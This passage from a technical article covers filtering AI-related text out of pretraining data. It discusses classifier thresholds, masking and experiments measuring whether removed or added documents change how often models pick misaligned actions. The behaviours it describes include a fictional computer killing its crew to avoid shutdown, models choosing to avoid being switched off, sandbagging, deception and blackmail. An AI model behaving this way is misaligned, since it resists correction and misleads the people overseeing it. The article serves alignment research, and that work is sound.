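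**Rewriting** changes what surrounds the text, or the text itself. Tice and colleagues suggest that the best approach may sometimes be a hybrid, in which developers add good examples, put natural discussion of misalignment in a new context and filter only selected harmful content. A cautious way to supply context is to leave the document alone and add a comment, such as this made-up one:

> The computer in this story kills the crew so that nobody can switch it off. A trustworthy system would have told them about the fault and let them shut it down.

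If the document is really a report about a school robot, a comment like this is out of place but leaves the original text intact. Rewriting the document is riskier because a model may introduce errors or drop useful facts.

Precision also affects how much GPU time the work takes. Minder and colleagues needed 0.9 seconds of GPU time per comment. At that rate, commenting on everything the loose classifier flagged in a 410-million-document corpus would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 920 for the strict one. Rewriting whole documents would take longer.

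**Masking**, the milder of Rathi and Radford's two token filters, lets the model read a few tokens or a whole passage without learning to predict them. If a classifier wrongly flags a 300-token passage in a 5,000-token article, masking the passage loses 6% of the article's tokens, while deleting the whole article loses them all. But the rest of the text can still reveal what the passage said. A model that isn't trained to predict "it opened the outer door" may still learn from the next paragraph that the computer killed the engineer. Replacing the passage with a placeholder hides its words but doesn't solve this problem.

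Developers who delete documents can replace them with carefully chosen ones. In its later training data, EleutherAI replaced the removed documents with others that contained blocked terms but that its classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Developers filtering AI-related text could do the same with tutorials, policy papers and stories about friendly robots, although more tutorials would not make up for a lost essay on AI ethics.

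### How to set the threshold

A threshold follows from the relative cost of the two mistakes. Count the cost of wrongly removing a harmless document as 1 and the cost of missing a target document as *k*. If a document has a probability *p* of being on target, keeping it has an expected cost of *pk* and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Removal is better when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If a false alarm (removing a harmless document) is as bad as a miss (keeping a target document), the developer should remove documents that are more than 50% likely to be targets. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 9%. EleutherAI's threshold of 0.0105 would be right if a miss were about 94 times as bad as a false alarm, provided that the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities. EleutherAI didn't derive the threshold this way, but the calculation shows how strongly a threshold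 this low favours recall.

Nobody has measured *k* for malevolent-AI fiction or AI-risk writing. A developer can at least make the judgement explicit by asking how many harmless articles about AI are worth losing to remove one hostile story. Switching from the strict classifier to the loose one removes 150 more target documents and 1,881 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a miss would have to be about 127 times as bad.

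A classifier's score usually overstates the probability that a document in the corpus is a target document, because target documents are far more common in most training sets than on the web. Dividing the score by one minus itself converts it to odds. Multiplying those odds by the odds of the target in the corpus, then dividing by its odds in the training set, gives the corrected odds. For a classifier trained on a balanced set and used at a prevalence of 1%, a score of 0.5 means a probability of only 1%, and a score of 0.99 means 50%.

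This correction assumes that the training documents differ from the corpus only in their mix of classes, which is seldom true. It is safer to divide the corpus into bands by score and have people read a few hundred random documents from each band. The table shows invented results for a corpus in which 1% of documents are positive.

| Score | Share of corpus | On target | Harmless documents per target document |
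|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | 0.85% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.60% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.00% | 4% | 24 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.00% | 0.4% | 249 |
| Below 0.1 | 94.55% | 0.035% | about 2,900 |

The developer should remove every band whose value in the last column is below *k*. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.9, and the filter removes 1.45% of the corpus with 63% precision and 91.5% recall. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 0.5, precision falls to 39%, and recall rises to 95.5%.

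A filter's overall precision can hide low precision among the documents that a looser threshold adds. In a filter with 39% precision at a threshold of 0.5, only 4% of the documents scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 are relevant. A developer who checked that band separately might send it to a larger model or down-weight it, and delete only the documents above 0.9.

The right setting also depends on what happens to the flagged documents:

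| Use | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring prevalence | any reasonable value | reviewers can correct the count by sampling flagged and unflagged documents |
| First stage of a cascade | as low as the budget for later stages allows | later stages can correct false alarms but not misses |
| Testing whether AI discourse affects models | low | leftover target text weakens the comparison |
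| Removing know-how | low, but only for technical writing | one missed paper may contain a whole method |
| Removing hostile fiction from a commercial model's data | high | stories about well-behaved AIs are rare and useful |
| Tagging | high enough that most tagged documents are on target | otherwise the tag may come to mean "about AI" |
| Masking passages | lower than for deleting documents | a false alarm loses only a passage |

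Precision needs to be measured again on each new crawl, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose AI-risk writing rises from 0.5% of one crawl to 2% of the next, and the classifier's recall and false-positive rate don't change. A threshold that gave 50% precision on the old crawl would give about 80% on the new one, so the developer could lower it to raise recall. But newer pages also contain far more ordinary news about AI companies, which could raise the false-positive rate and cancel out the gain in precision.

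## Does removing the flagged text change the trained model?

The right threshold for a classifier depends on how much harm a missed document does, which researchers can't measure with labelled documents. Those only let them check whether the classifier follows its definition. To find out whether text that fits the definition affects a model, they have to train models with and without that text and compare how they behave. Tice and colleagues did this using their blocklist, in what they describe as the first controlled study of the hypothesis that such text affects a model's behaviour.

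### Four corpora and 4,174 questions

They trained four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got the unfiltered text. Another got the text that remained after blocklist filtering, with some of it repeated to replace what was removed. The other two got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs took misaligned actions for one model and aligned actions for the other.

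Every model then answered 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from sources such as blog posts and podcasts, and the synthetic documents used scenarios from these questions. It wrote the other 1,503 from textbook chapters, and these had no matching synthetic documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

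| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus aligned AIs | 4% | 4% |

Filtering cut misaligned choices by 14 points on one evaluation set and 18 on the other, and it barely affected ability. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 across seven capability tests and the unfiltered one 0.49. Adding good examples to the corpus reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, and once those examples were included, filtering reduced them by only another 2 to 5 points.

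The extra misaligned documents had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones, so that model may have learned about particular scenarios rather than AIs in general. When Tice and colleagues put misaligned documents only into midtraining, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, the rates rose to 67% and 60%. When they added them only in a final billion tokens of training, the rates reached 74% and 68%. They have no clear explanation for why less text had a larger effect. If natural text works the same way, a developer should filter midtraining data most carefully, and there is much less of it to filter.

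### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models in the same way, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives results on the article questions under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's message).

| Training data | Before post-training | After: "an AI assistant" | After: "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
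|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Plus misaligned AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Plus misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Plus aligned AIs, throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus aligned AIs | 4% | 11% | 7% |

Across the four system prompts tested, the filtered model's advantage on these questions shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10. Among models with good examples, the filtered ones ranged from 3 points better to 2 points worse than the unfiltered ones.

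In the third row, the model trained on extra misaligned documents throughout ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A classifier could therefore identify misaligned text correctly and still remove something useful. But the model given such documents only in midtraining stayed worse than the unfiltered one, so the benefit is not dependable.

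The safety examples in the post-training data also dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, not with an AI's own deception or pursuit of power. Better-targeted post-training might shrink the remaining gaps.

Filtering did not clearly protect models against later training on harmful advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models (trained them further on a small dataset) on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, and all four became broadly misaligned. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, occurs in many models, and no version of the corpus consistently reduced it.

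### A test on a more capable model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same synthetic documents on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning post-training but no safety training.

The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller. That order did not hold on tests less like the documents. On five of seven chat tests, the aligned-document and misaligned-document models scored about the same. The aligned-document model did better on a blackmail test, and the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on all seven. The models' average scores did not differ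 significantly on tests where they acted through tools.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. It removed no text, so its results don't show that a filter would fail. But they show that a change in answers to two-choice questions can disappear in more realistic tests, and the published evidence for filtering AI discourse comes from questions of that kind.

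### Which text caused the fall?

The blocklist removed 46.5 billion tokens, including programming tutorials, company news and some articles that had nothing to do with AI. The fall from 45% to 31% came from removing all of that text together, so we can't tell whether malevolent-AI fiction, AI-risk writing or other text was responsible.

Neutral text is a plausible candidate because a model trained on little text about AI may treat "You are an AI" as introducing an ordinary person, and ordinary people in web text seldom plot to avoid being switched off. If so, tutorials and product news would matter because the model learns from them that AIs are a distinct kind of character. This is speculation, but a personality test gives it a little support. The filtered model scored closer to chance than the unfiltered one on questions about traits such as narcissism, and Tice and colleagues think it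 probably hadn't learned well how an AI should behave. But that alone would also have pushed its answers to the two-choice questions towards 50%, and they moved further from 50% instead.

Studies that added stories give mixed evidence about fiction. Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 pieces of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These had a much smaller effect than the scenario-based documents, perhaps because most of each story was about something else. Kutasov and colleagues, working with a more capable model, found a significant effect with only 14 million tokens of their stories. Neither group tested removing bad stories on its own.

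Chance could also account for part of the difference. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and their error bars cover variation between eight ways of presenting the questions, not between training runs. They cite evidence that training is fairly stable from run to run, but they did not measure this on these questions. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The 14-point fall would then be two standard deviations, which is suggestive, and the 6-point rise from misaligned documents would be less than one.

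Small models also tend to favour an option because of its position. Averaging over both orders pulls a biased model's score towards 50%, and the unfiltered model had the strongest position bias. A model that always took the first option on 20% of the questions, and chose the misaligned action on 31% of the rest, would score 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31%, or about 35%. A bias of that size would explain 4 of the 14 points.

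### The missing experiment

Separating these explanations requires removing one kind of text at a time. Nobody has published such an experiment. It would compare an unfiltered model with five others:

| Text removed | What a fall in misaligned choices would suggest |
|---|---|
| Malevolent-AI fiction only | Stories affect conduct, and a fiction filter is worth building |
| AI-risk writing only | Sincere claims about AIs affect conduct |
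| Neutral AI text only | Much of the blocklist's effect came from text outside both targets |
| Random text unrelated to AI | The change comes from the procedure, not the subject |
| All three kinds of AI text | The original result holds with a better classifier |

The kinds of text differ greatly in quantity, which complicates matched removal. For example, a corpus might contain 0.5 billion tokens of malevolent-AI fiction, 2.5 billion of AI-risk writing and 25 billion of neutral AI text. Removing 0.5 billion tokens of each would compare their effects per token, but would leave 80% of the AI-risk writing in place. Removing all of each would show what a real filter could achieve, but would need a separate random control for each amount. The experiment should include both comparisons if the budget allows.

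Minder and colleagues masked whole flagged documents instead of deleting them, so their filtered and unfiltered models received the same batches in the same order, with no replacement text to confound the comparison. Their filter targeted harmful text in general, so their results don't show the effect of removing only malevolent-AI fiction and AI-risk writing.

People would have to check samples of each group before training. If a third of the "fiction" were really news about AI companies, a fall in the first row would be hard to interpret.

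Repeating the runs is the main expense. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one model takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about six runs per condition. Six conditions would then require 36 models and cost roughly $1.3 million, not counting the extra random controls.

A pilot could use far less compute. Tice and colleagues have released their models and filtered corpora, so someone could take the filtered model and add one kind of natural text back during a final billion tokens of training. Each run should take less than 40 GPU-hours. Concentrating the text near the end of training would probably exaggerate its effect, since such text is normally scattered through a corpus, but the runs could still show which kind has the largest effect.

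The same design can compare two classifiers. Researchers would train one model without the documents that only the first classifier flags, and another without an equal amount of text that only the second flags. This comparison is useful because a classifier with better test scores can still produce a worse filter, as happened with Anthropic's weapons filter.

### Choosing text by its predicted effect

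Developers could also judge documents by what training on them would do, rather than by their topic. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Anthropic researchers who built the weapons filter, tried this for fine-tuning in *Alignment Forecasting*, using datasets of about 1,000 examples. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception, became clearly more common.

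Large models that simply read part of a dataset were poor at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise. The best one had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour rose than to one where it didn't.

The paper's own system scored 0.80. An AI auditor inspects the dataset, and another model rates how strongly the data encourages each misbehaviour and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often each misbehaviour usually appears and how prone the target model already is to it.

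They then used the forecasts to help a classifier decide which examples to drop. On a test set that was half harmless, a quarter flattery and a quarter *sandbagging* (deliberately poor work), the forecasts raised the classifier's F1 from 0.66 to 0.75. It still caught only 21% of the sandbagging examples, up from 2%.

The harder test used 1,000 ordinary chat examples that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. On three models, fine-tuning added less misalignment after forecast-based filtering than after filtering with a plain content classifier, and on a fourth the two methods tied. But the forecast-based filter removed 244 examples and the content classifier only 109, so part of its advantage could come from removing more examples. To check this, Chen, Lee and colleagues also removed 244 examples at random. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of misaligned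 answers.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than forecast-based filtering. On Qwen3.5-4B, random deletion doubled the damage, although there is no obvious reason why losing a random quarter of a harmless dataset should do that. Chance probably explains much of the variation. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, forecast-based filtering was indistinguishable from no filtering.

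Filtering by predicted effect therefore seems somewhat better than filtering by content labels at finding bad examples, but it has not yet clearly improved a model's open-ended behaviour. It also still relies on content, because it forecasts the effect of a whole dataset and then uses a classifier to drop individual examples that display the predicted misbehaviour. In pretraining, it would probably flag a story about a lying computer for much the same reason an ordinary classifier would. It has not been tested on pretraining data, where each document is one of hundreds of millions rather than one of a thousand and so has far less influence.

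### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate how a trained model would differ if one document had been absent, without retraining it. For a corpus of *n* documents, the estimated effect of removing document *z* is

change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* measures how strongly the model favours misaligned answers, and *L*(*z*) is its prediction error on the document. The symbol ∇ means the slope of a quantity as the model's parameters change. *H* describes how sharply the error on the whole corpus curves, and so how much the other documents limit changes to each parameter.

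Suppose a model has one parameter and 1,000 training documents. The slope of *f* is 3, the curvature *H* is 2, and the slope of one document's error is −0.4. Because this last slope is negative, training on the document pushes the parameter up, and a higher parameter means more misaligned answers. Removing the document changes *f* by (1/1,000) × 3 × (1/2) × (−0.4), or −0.0006, so the document was slightly harmful. With 6.9 billion parameters, *H* would have about 48 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

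A developer could check a classifier by sampling 1,000 documents each from malevolent-AI fiction, AI-risk writing, neutral AI text and the rest of the corpus, then estimating each document's influence on the trained model. If the fiction were no more harmful on average than the neutral text, the label would identify a document's subject but not its effect on the model. Reading the most harmful documents that the classifier did not flag would be just as useful, since they might include stories with no telltale words.

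Tice and colleagues suggest tracing behaviour to particular training examples as future work, as do Chen, Lee and colleagues, but neither group has done it. Influence estimates describe small changes to a finished model, so adding up the influence of a million documents may not predict the effect of removing them all. The estimates also depend on the behaviour chosen for *f*. If *f* comes from two-choice questions based on safety essays, documents that resemble those essays may rank highly even if they have little effect on how a model acts elsewhere.

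A developer can test the estimates before relying on them by training one model on midtraining data without the documents ranked most harmful, and another without a random set of the same size. If the first model doesn't behave better than the second over several runs, the ranking is no better a guide than the labels it was meant to check.
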